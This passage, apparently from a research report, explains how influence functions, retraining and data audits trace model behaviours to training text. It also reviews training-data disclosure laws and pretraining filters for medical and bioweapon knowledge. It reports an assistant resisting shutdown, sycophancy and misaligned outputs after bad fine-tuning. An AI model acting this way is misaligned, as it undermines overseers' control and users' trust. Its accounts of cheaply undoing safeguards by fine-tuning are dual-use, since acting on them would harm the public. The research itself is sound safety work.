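A toy model has two weights and is trained on a corpus of 1,000 texts. Raising the first weight by one unit adds 2 to the score for mobilising, and raising the second adds 1, so the gradient of the score is ∇f = (2, 1). The training loss has a curvature of 10 in the first weight and 1 in the second, which means the corpus constrains the first weight more tightly. The table compares two of the texts.

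| | News report of a war | Essay on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Influence, ignoring curvature | +2 | −1 |
| Influence, with curvature | +0.2 | −1 |

Many other news reports already affect the first weight, so one more barely changes it, and the news report's influence is 2/10 = 0.2. Few other documents affect the weight that the essay changes, so the essay's influence is five times as large, in the opposite direction. Removing the essay would raise the score for mobilising by about 0.001. If we ignored curvature, the news report would seem to matter twice as much as the essay.

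#### Large models

For a model with 52 billion weights, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights, when the previous record was about 300 million.

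In their best-known example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the answer but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal tells a spaceship's crew how much it enjoys working with people. Another influential text described a man dying of thirst in a desert.

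This fits Kutasov and colleagues' suspicion that models fall back on stories about AI, but doesn't confirm it. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the answer, while the team calculated influence for a model that had only been pretrained. They also searched only a fraction of the corpus, so they may have missed more influential texts, and they did not retrain the model on data without Hal.

They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so removing a few famous essays on deterrence is unlikely to change a model much. And a text had almost no influence unless the words resembling the prompt came before the words resembling the answer. Counts of how often diseases are mentioned near demographic groups usually ignore word order, which could be another reason they predict a model's answers poorly.

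#### Checking the estimates

The formula assumes that training has reached the best possible weights and that only one set of weights is best. Neither is true of a language model, because developers stop training earlier and many different sets of weights fit the corpus about equally well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions often match real retraining poorly. They explain that the functions approximate something closer to the effect of a small nudge from the text that keeps the model near its current weights and outputs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the results of removing or reweighting the data.

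According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers check the estimates in two main ways. They retrain models on random parts of the data and see whether the scores predict how the models' outputs differ, or they see whether texts already known to support an answer rank near the top.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined the second check with retraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed set.

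The results varied widely. For constructions such as "There are few cars", the best method drew up to 86% of its top ten from the removed sentences. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best score was 35%. The simplest method, which ignores curvature (the middle row of the toy table), was consistently the weakest.

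The figure for facts may make tracing look slightly worse than it is. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences could still affect the model by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general, but they are little help to someone trying to correct an error. If the same happened with *Chevron*, most of the top-ranked texts might mention federal agencies without stating the rule of deference. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that acting on such scores could lead people to blame or remove the wrong data.

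#### From facts to behaviours

Recent work applies influence functions to broad behaviours instead of single answers. Paulo and colleagues did this for the models that became misaligned after training on bad career advice. They collected ten answers to each test question, had another model score them, and used the gradient that separates bad answers from good ones as ∇f. This keeps features that all the answers share, such as being written in English, from dominating the influence scores.

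They then retrained the model 12 times for each selection of data, varying the starting weights and the order of the examples. Removing a random fifth of the bad advice left the rate of misaligned answers at about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore help identify which examples cause the misaligned answers. The small drop to 40% also shows that the bad behaviour didn't depend on a few especially harmful examples.

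Influence turned out to be different from harmfulness. A safety classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly in a mixture of the two, and influence scores did noticeably worse. But removing data by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing it by the classifier's scores. Influence rankings from one model also worked less well on others, so a list of the texts that make Olmo escalate might not apply to GPT or Claude.

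*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring influence on a particular answer gives too much weight to its wording. When a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and free speech laws, ordinary influence functions ranked training examples about legal terms and tax relief highest. The paper replaced ∇f with the gradient of a direction inside the model that represents a trait, here "evil", and the top examples were then about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. In retraining tests on four datasets, including one of bad medical advice, filtering by this method changed the trait more predictably than filtering by ordinary influence.

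A faster method skips the gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the trait direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and often worked about as well. It sometimes failed completely when the training data was very different from the behaviour, as when mistakes in school mathematics made a model more "evil". This is a serious drawback in investigations related to war, where the suspect texts may look nothing like a request for advice.

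Both teams traced behaviour to small fine-tuning datasets. At the speeds Kowal and colleagues report, scoring OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents on the same hardware would take about 118 years with ordinary influence functions and nearly 6 with the shortcut. Many machines could share the work, but the amount of computation explains why researchers usually score a sample. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the formula to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to pretraining data. The shutdown example lacked this link, though the method's speed and accuracy tests used a model with under two million weights in the layers analysed.

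### Retraining

Retraining is the reference test because it changes only the training text. If two models are trained the same way, except that one is trained without a certain set of documents, a difference in behaviour that persists across several runs of each must come from those documents.

Adding text to the training data tests whether it can teach a behaviour, and removing text tests whether a model can learn the behaviour without it. If strategic essays and war reporting are each enough to teach a model to escalate, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both has a large effect. A text may therefore teach a behaviour even if removing it has no effect. Tests on facts by Sindlinger and colleagues seem to show this. Their Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. After the team removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each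 fact, along with many that mentioned only one half, a retrained model still got about 400 of them right. It may have learned some from related facts or from sentences that the filter missed, and guessed others from the list of possible answers.

Adding text can show that a kind of document is able to change behaviour, but the amount normally found in a corpus may be too small to have that effect. Tice and colleagues tested both adding and removing text about AI, and the documents they added had a much larger effect than the natural text they removed.

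#### Cost

Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI models. With 256 chips working together, that is just over three days. Training a model of the same size on the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would take roughly eleven times as long, and a proper comparison needs several such runs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that a team may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run and may then have to start again.

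Tests on grammar take far less computing, since small models can learn grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours (hours on one such chip) for their whole project, including failed runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 to check influence scores by retraining.

Another way to save money is to start from a published checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and continue training with the suspect text added. In the study by Tice and colleagues, midtraining used about a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, so a test confined to midtraining should cost about a tenth as much as one that repeats pretraining. This method can't show the effect of removing the text, because the checkpoint was already trained on it.

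Researchers can also trace a behaviour without any new training by comparing checkpoints saved at different stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at successive points in the training of three model families. Sycophancy was well established by the end of pretraining and training on example conversations, and later training on human preferences had a smaller and less consistent effect. Such a comparison shows the stage at which a behaviour appears, but not which texts caused it.

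#### Small models as stand-ins

Most teams retrain small models and hope that large ones would respond the same way. Experiments by Kim and colleagues offer some support for this, because the link between word frequencies and accuracy held for models with 400 million to 3.4 billion weights.

But an effect measured in small models can differ in size from the same effect in large ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the effect of removing it grew steadily with model size. Even when trained on all the medical text, the smaller models did too badly on medical exams for the exams to show any effect of removing it, so the team measured how well these models predicted medical articles instead.

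Small models may also learn from different texts than large ones do, as the contrast between Hal and the Anglican bishops suggests. I would trust results from a small model more for the direction of an effect than for its magnitude. Training models at three or four sizes is better than training many at one size, because a trend across sizes gives at least some basis for predicting what a larger model would do.

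### Audits without the corpus

Outsiders can't use any of these methods when a developer keeps the corpus secret, but they can still try to infer its contents from what the model writes.

Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model finds it less surprising than similar documents. It is designed for single documents, and adding up many uncertain verdicts gives a poor picture of the whole corpus. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, tried to estimate the shares directly:

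1. They train a classifier to sort text into categories such as code, books and web pages.
2. They test it on labelled text to learn how often it confuses each category with the others.
3. They have the model write freely in response to neutral prompts, and classify the results.
4. They work out which mixture would have produced those results, given the classifier's known errors.

Suppose there are only two categories, news and law. The classifier recognises 90% of news but mistakes 20% of legal text for news, and it labels 34% of the model's writing as news. If *x* is the true share of news, then

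0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.34

so x = 0.2. The raw count would have overstated the share of news by 14 percentage points.

The team tested the method on eight models with published training data mixtures. They measured overlap accuracy, which is 100% when the estimated shares are exactly right and falls by one point for every percentage point of text assigned to the wrong category.

| Categories | Models tested | LLMSurgeon | Best result from membership tests |
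|---|---|---|---|
| 6 broad types of text | 4 | 79–95% | 40–48% |
| 17 sources in the Pile | 3 | 62–66% | 53–59% |
| 87 programming languages | 1 | 30% | 28% |

Even the top row is less impressive than it looks, because web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. An auditor who guessed that the corpus was entirely web pages would score 76% without examining the model. With 17 categories, the method puts more than a third of the text in the wrong category, so it would be unwise to use it to decide whether a closed model was trained on too little legal text.

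The method also assumes that a model's legal writing resembles the legal text it learned from, and that its free writing reflects the proportions in its corpus. Post-training could easily make both assumptions false, since it teaches a model to write like an assistant whatever the subject. The auditor must supply the list of categories, so the method can't detect a source missing from that list. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey that covers several methods of this kind, suggests using them for a rough profile of the subjects and languages in a closed model's training data, which seems reasonable.

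### An audit of the escalation claim

An auditor could combine these methods to test, for example, Panda and Reddie's claim that strategic literature makes models escalate. The auditor would need an open model such as Olmo 3 and a fixed measure of escalation, such as how often the model chooses a nuclear option in a set of crises. The table lists the steps in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

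| Step | Result that would support the claim | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's checkpoints from each stage | The base model already favours escalation | Which pretraining texts are responsible |
| Search the corpus | Strategic texts match the model's reasoning more often than their share of the corpus predicts | Whether the model would give the same advice without them |
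| Calculate influence | Strategic texts push towards escalation more than war reporting or other political writing does | Whether removing all of them would change the model |
| Retrain with extra strategic texts | Escalation rises | Whether the usual amount has any effect |
| Retrain without strategic texts | Escalation falls more than it does after removing random political writing | Whether larger models, or ones with different post-training, would respond the same way |

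The first step, comparing the base model with the finished assistant, could nearly complete the audit. If only the finished assistant tended to escalate, post-training would be a much more likely cause than Schelling and Kahn's writing in the pretraining data. Base models follow instructions badly, so the auditor should compare the probabilities that each checkpoint gives to two fixed endings of the same crisis, one with a strike and one with talks.

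The same pair of endings helps with influence. For each training text *z*, the auditor would calculate

ΔI(z) = I(z, strike) − I(z, talks)

where I is the text's influence on the probability of that ending. A text that merely teaches the model to write about crises should affect both endings about equally and largely cancel out. Using many different crises would reduce the risk of finding texts that share only the wording of one.

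A random sample of the corpus would contain very few texts about strategy. If one document in 100,000 is about nuclear strategy, a sample of 5 million documents would include about 50. The auditor should so search the corpus for as many strategic texts as possible, add them all to the sample, and compare their average score with the averages for war reporting and other political essays. A higher average for the strategic texts would justify the cost of retraining, while a lower one would weaken the claim without refuting it, because influence functions often missed the right sentences in the tests on facts.

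The earlier design for this experiment had three training runs on each of four versions of the corpus. With models the size of those that Tice and colleagues trained, it would need about 240,000 H100 hours and cost roughly $420,000. A pilot with models a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the text, would need about a hundredth of that. Such small models couldn't reason about a crisis, but the auditor could still compare the probabilities they assign to the two endings and find out whether the filter worked before paying for the larger runs.

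If removing the strategic texts makes no difference, the auditor should train another version of the model without either the strategic texts or the war reporting. If escalation falls only when both are missing, the model can learn to escalate from either.

An outsider could do very little of this for GPT-5.2 and the Claude models, whose wargames prompted much of this debate. Even at its most accurate, LLMSurgeon misplaced about 5% of the text, thousands of times the share of training data that strategic literature probably makes up. An auditor could ask a model to continue an unusual passage from one of Schelling's books, and a long, exact continuation would be strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. It would not show that the passage affected the model's advice, and only the developers have the data to find out.

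## What developers disclose about their training data

To find out whether a model such as GPT-5.2 learned to escalate from its corpus, an outsider would need five kinds of information from its developer:

- The share of training that each subject received, counted after any repetition. A list of what the company collected isn't enough, since repeating other sources cut case law's share of the Common Pile by more than half.
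- The dates of each source. Legal text that stops in 2023 can't include the decision that overruled *Chevron*.
- The share of each language. Without it, nobody can check whether a model that showed restraint in Japanese had read much Japanese.
- The filters and what they removed. Casper and colleagues note that developers often leave out how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in some models and fails in others.
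- Access to the text itself, or at least to a search index. No list of sources shows whether the accounts of a border dispute all take one side.

Anyone can get most of this for Olmo 3 by downloading its data. Commercial developers publish far less, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training data.

### How much developers publish

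The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

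The fall since 2024 was probably smaller than it looks. In 2025 the team made several indicators stricter and added four companies that averaged under 22. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for nearly half the drop. But some of the decline must be real. Meta lost 29 points and, according to Stanford HAI, released no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

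Only 20 of the 100 indicators concern data, and a company could satisfy all of them without revealing how much medical text it used. The indicator for domain composition requires companies to disclose the share of each main kind of source, such as news, social media and code, but these need not include medicine or law.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the indicators to the pretraining of 41 model releases. Of these, 27 were open-weight, meaning the developer had published the weights but little of the data or code. The other 14 were fully open, meaning the developer had published enough for outsiders to rebuild much of the work. The study included no closed models, such as Claude or GPT-5.2. The open-weight releases scored an average of 5.2 out of 24 and the fully open ones 16.1, although this gap partly follows from how Islam and Zaman defined the groups.

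| Requirement | Open-weight releases that met it (of 27) | Fully open releases that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of acquiring the data | 5 | 14 |
| Techniques for processing the data | 6 | 14 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the corpus | 0 | 14 |
| Shares by domain | 0 | 3 |
| Shares by language | 2 | 0 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |

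The low numbers for fully open releases show how strict the requirements are. Olmo 3 gets no credit for outside access even though anyone can download its data, presumably because its documents don't name an organisation that has it. Pythia gets no credit for disclosing shares by domain, although it was trained on the Pile, whose creators published the share of every source. Outsiders can work out the missing figures for these models, as Chen and colleagues did when they counted diseases in the Pile, but they usually can't do this for an open-weight model with a secret corpus.

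Meta has only partly disclosed what its Llama models were trained on. For Llama 1, it listed seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 4.5% from books and 2.5% from the research site arXiv. For Llama 2, it said only that it used a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it reported 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Medicine, law and war presumably fall mostly under general knowledge, so what Meta published is consistent with medical text making up either 1% or 20% of the corpus.

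Scores show a weak downward trend across releases. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 of the 17 changes would be falls about 17% of the time. Older releases also had more time to accumulate documentation, which may have raised their scores. The decline is clearer in some families, such as DeepSeek's, where the score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

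A total score can also stay the same when what developers disclose changes. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained credit for disclosing its data shares by domain and lost the credit OLMo 2 had received for disclosing the amount of computing used. That change made Olmo 3's disclosures more useful for testing claims about composition.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules in the European Union and California bear on training data. The table gives their position in December 2026.

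| Rule | Start date | Who sees the information | Would it reveal the share of medical, legal or military text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training content | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Anyone | No |
| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, on request | Possibly, but not to the public |
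| EU data governance for high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Regulators | Possibly for some medical and court systems, but not for military ones |
| California's training data law (AB 2013) | January 2026 | Anyone | No |

#### The EU summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in and expressly exempts them from disclosing the exact mix of their sources.

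Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text would fall in the same range as a corpus three thousand times smaller. Developers must also describe the types of content in general terms, and the form's examples include scientific text and legal documents. A summary might therefore show that a corpus contains legal text, but not how much.

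Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type they used. A developer that built a corpus the size of Olmo 3's entirely from public datasets would not have to name an archive of 170 billion tokens of court decisions. Developers have to disclose even less about licensed text. A company that bought access to a publisher's medical journals would have to disclose only that it had licensed some text.

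The most useful part of the form for outsiders is probably the list of websites. Developers that collect web pages themselves must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A researcher could sort these sites by subject and look for medical journals, court archives or .mil addresses. Developers don't have to disclose how much text came from each site or how many times the model was trained on it. The list also leaves out pages they got from a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl.

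Few developers had published a public summary of their training data by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, came first with 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's document got 33%. In response to a question about whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

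These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the corpus. Bria AI, for example, scored 87% for a model trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data.

Enforcement began in late August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the office. The Commission has not named the companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative, so the formal requests are a change.

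A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in Payne's wargames, but not to GPT-5.2. Even full compliance would not reveal what share of either model's training data is strategic writing.

#### High-risk systems and California

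The AI Act's data-governance rules address composition more directly. They require the training data of a high-risk system to be relevant to its purpose and sufficiently representative, and developers must check it for biases. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed them.

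The rules will cover many medical devices that use AI, as well as tools that help courts research and apply the law. They will not cover a private lawyer's AI research tool merely because it deals with law, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's language model may never have seen the model's training text, so it may be unable to say how representative that text was.

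California's law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, when it was collected, whether it was cleaned and whether it includes copyrighted material. The collection dates could help someone investigating whether a system's answers reflect outdated law or medicine. But developers can give the amount of data as a general range, and the law does not require a breakdown by subject. It also exempts systems built for military or national security purposes and available only to federal bodies.

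### Reasons for secrecy

Developers' main argument for withholding details of their training data is competition. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it had built the dataset. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the state's training data law would force it to give up trade secrets. The European Commission partly accepts this argument, and designed its disclosure form so that companies can keep secret exactly how they select their data.

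Kim and colleagues found that changing which documents a model trains on can raise its accuracy considerably, so developers have some reason to keep a good selection secret. But a competitor would learn very little from knowing that 6% of a corpus is medical and 3% is legal. Developers therefore have a much stronger case for withholding exact sources, filters and repetition rates than for withholding rounded shares by subject.

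In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that developers became secretive partly to avoid liability. The obvious worry is copyright, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A list of books or websites helps an author decide whether to sue, but the share of medical text in the training data does not identify anyone's work.

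Security is a more serious objection to publishing sources. The experiment on medical misinformation showed that very little false text can make a model more harmful, and an attacker who knew which websites a company collects text from, and when, would know where to plant it. Publishing everything that a safety filter removed would give people a convenient collection of dangerous documents. Disclosing what share of the training data each subject makes up carries neither risk.

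The EU's form therefore requires some of the information that is riskiest for developers to disclose and omits some of the safest. This suits its main purpose of helping people enforce their rights, since a publisher needs to know whether a company took its articles. But someone investigating why a model recommends an outdated treatment would learn more from a table of the training data's subjects and dates.

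Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small open-source teams have completed the form, so large companies could too. This is a good response to complaints about paperwork, but a weak response to the worry that disclosure helps competitors, because a team that already publishes its data has no secret to lose. IBM's score of 95 is better evidence that a commercial company can be open and still compete, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value openness more than the general public does.

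### Confidential access

A company could also let outsiders examine its corpus without publishing it. The Transparency Index has an indicator for this, which a developer meets by naming one financially independent organisation with direct access to its data. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met it.

An auditor could estimate the larger shares of the training data from a small sample. If legal text made up 1% of the data, a random sample of 10,000 passages would usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%, provided the auditor sorted the passages correctly. The sample would have to come from the text as it was used in training, including repetitions. The company could then publish the estimate without releasing any documents.

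Texts on nuclear strategy are probably too rare for such a sample to capture, so the auditor would need a search index like the one behind OLMoTrace. A company could run the index on its own computers and set it to return only counts. A researcher could then ask how many documents from each year mention *Chevron*, or how often a disease appears near the name of an ethnic group. The company would have to limit the number of queries, because someone who can check the count of any phrase can gradually reconstruct the text around it.

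The European Commission encourages developers to tell rightsholders, and anyone else with a legitimate interest who asks, whether they trained on material from a particular website. Answering is voluntary, and a yes or no would not reveal how much of the site was in the training data.

The AI Office has the strongest claim to access. Developers must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it. The office can demand that documentation and run its own evaluations of a model, so it could ask a company what share of its training data covers each subject and publish rounded figures. According to Mondaq, its requests about training data have so far concerned copyright and missing summaries.

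The main weakness of confidential access is that the public must trust both the auditor and the company. A company could show the auditor a cleaner corpus than the one it used, or refuse permission to publish an embarrassing result. Letting the auditor draw the sample directly from the training records, and agreeing on the right to publish before the work starts, would reduce both risks. Other researchers still couldn't repeat the analysis, so the audit would be weaker evidence than an open corpus, but much better than the guesses outsiders now make about commercial models.

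## Removing text before training

If an audit finds documents that teach a model something its developer doesn't want it to learn, the developer can remove them before training the next model. Most research on this kind of data filtering concerns dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious. In principle, developers could also remove outdated law or writing that favours escalation, but such text is harder to define and find.

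### The pipeline and its arithmetic

Researchers call the subject that a model should not learn the forget domain, and the subjects it should still learn the retain domain. Building and testing a filter takes roughly seven steps:

1. Define the forget domain, ideally so clearly that two people would sort the same documents in the same way.
2. Label a sample of text as inside or outside it.
3. Train a classifier on the sample to score new text.
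4. Set a threshold, the score above which text counts as unwanted.
5. Score the whole corpus and remove everything above the threshold.
6. Train a model on the remaining text.
7. Test the model on both domains and compare it with one trained on the full corpus.

The threshold involves a trade-off between recall (R), the share of the unwanted text that the filter catches, and precision (P), the share of the removed text that really was unwanted. If the corpus contains M tokens of unwanted text, then

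tokens removed = RM / P

unwanted tokens left = (1 − R)M

Suppose a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains 5 billion medical ones, and a filter has 95% recall and 50% precision. The filter removes 9.5 billion tokens, of which 4.75 billion are medical, and leaves 250 million medical tokens in the corpus. That is as much text as about 31,000 journal articles of 8,000 tokens each, although much of it would probably be passing mentions that don't look medical.

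The 4.75 billion tokens removed by mistake are under 1% of the non-medical text, but most of them would come from subjects that resemble medicine. If the corpus had 10 billion tokens of biology and all the mistakes were there, biology would lose nearly half its text.

Lowering the threshold catches more medical text but also wrongly removes more non-medical text. With 99% recall and 25% precision, the filter would leave only 50 million medical tokens, but it would remove about 10 billion more tokens of other text.

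### Medicine as a test case

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It was their forget domain, the subject to be removed, and biology was the most closely related subject to retain. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, and no experiment can show that a filter removed an ability the unfiltered model never had. Medicine overlaps with biology, much as dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. Small models can also learn some medicine, and existing exams measure it. But even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages, so they had to train on pages selected for educational value.

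Earlier filters removed whole documents, but a single document often mixes subjects. One page in their data was about growing plants without soil and included a sentence on foodborne illness. A document filter has to either delete the gardening or keep the medicine. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, in two ways:

- Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in place for the model to read, but training does not adjust the weights to predict them.
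- Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

To label tokens, they used the same kind of feature-finding tool as Wang and colleagues, applied to Gemma 2, a Google model. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter".

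Running this tool on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

#### Results

For models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford expressed the damage as a compute slowdown:

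slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical articles equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. After token removal, the model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

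The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less exact than it looks. The team followed a standard rule under which training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the smallest model needed about 1/870 as much compute as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is beyond that range and presumably comes from extending the trend to models smaller than any the team trained.

The exam results don't depend on this extrapolation. The filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

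The models also gave free-form answers to common health questions, and a Claude model graded the answers. After token filtering, the answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, though one figure in the paper shows a drop of up to twentyfold. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. Filtering removed the knowledge but did not train the models to decline questions they could no longer answer, which would be better for patients than confident false answers.

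#### Refusal

A model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise questions it should refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained the large models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

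Rathi and Radford think a model can easily refuse questions about a removed subject because it only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. In another test that supports this, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a developer that removed both subjects would find it hard to make a model refuse questions about one but attempt questions about the other.

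### Biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone build a weapon, such as research on making viruses spread more easily. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

To save computing, the filter first checked each document against a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, and the rest stayed in the corpus without further checks. Because only 8.4% of the pretraining documents reached the classifier, it used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

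A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the list had caught. It removed 9.36% of the midtraining documents, compared with 4.96% for the version with the classifier. If the classifier was right, only 53% of the documents the stricter filter deleted were unwanted, close to the 50% precision in the invented example.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on threat-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a harder version, in which models rated each answer separately instead of comparing the options. On tests of unrelated subjects, including law and history, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

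O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added in post-training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. A hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a model for ordinary reasons might therefore accidentally disable safeguards added in post-training.

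They also tried adding false biology documents late in training, hoping this would protect the models better than filtering alone. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is cheap, so the cost of computing is a weak barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50.

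The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology papers they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so collecting the text could cost far more than the computing. This barrier hardly exists for medicine and law, because anyone can download PubMed articles and court opinions.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the durability of data filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Fine-tuning larger models cost more, up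 to about $80.

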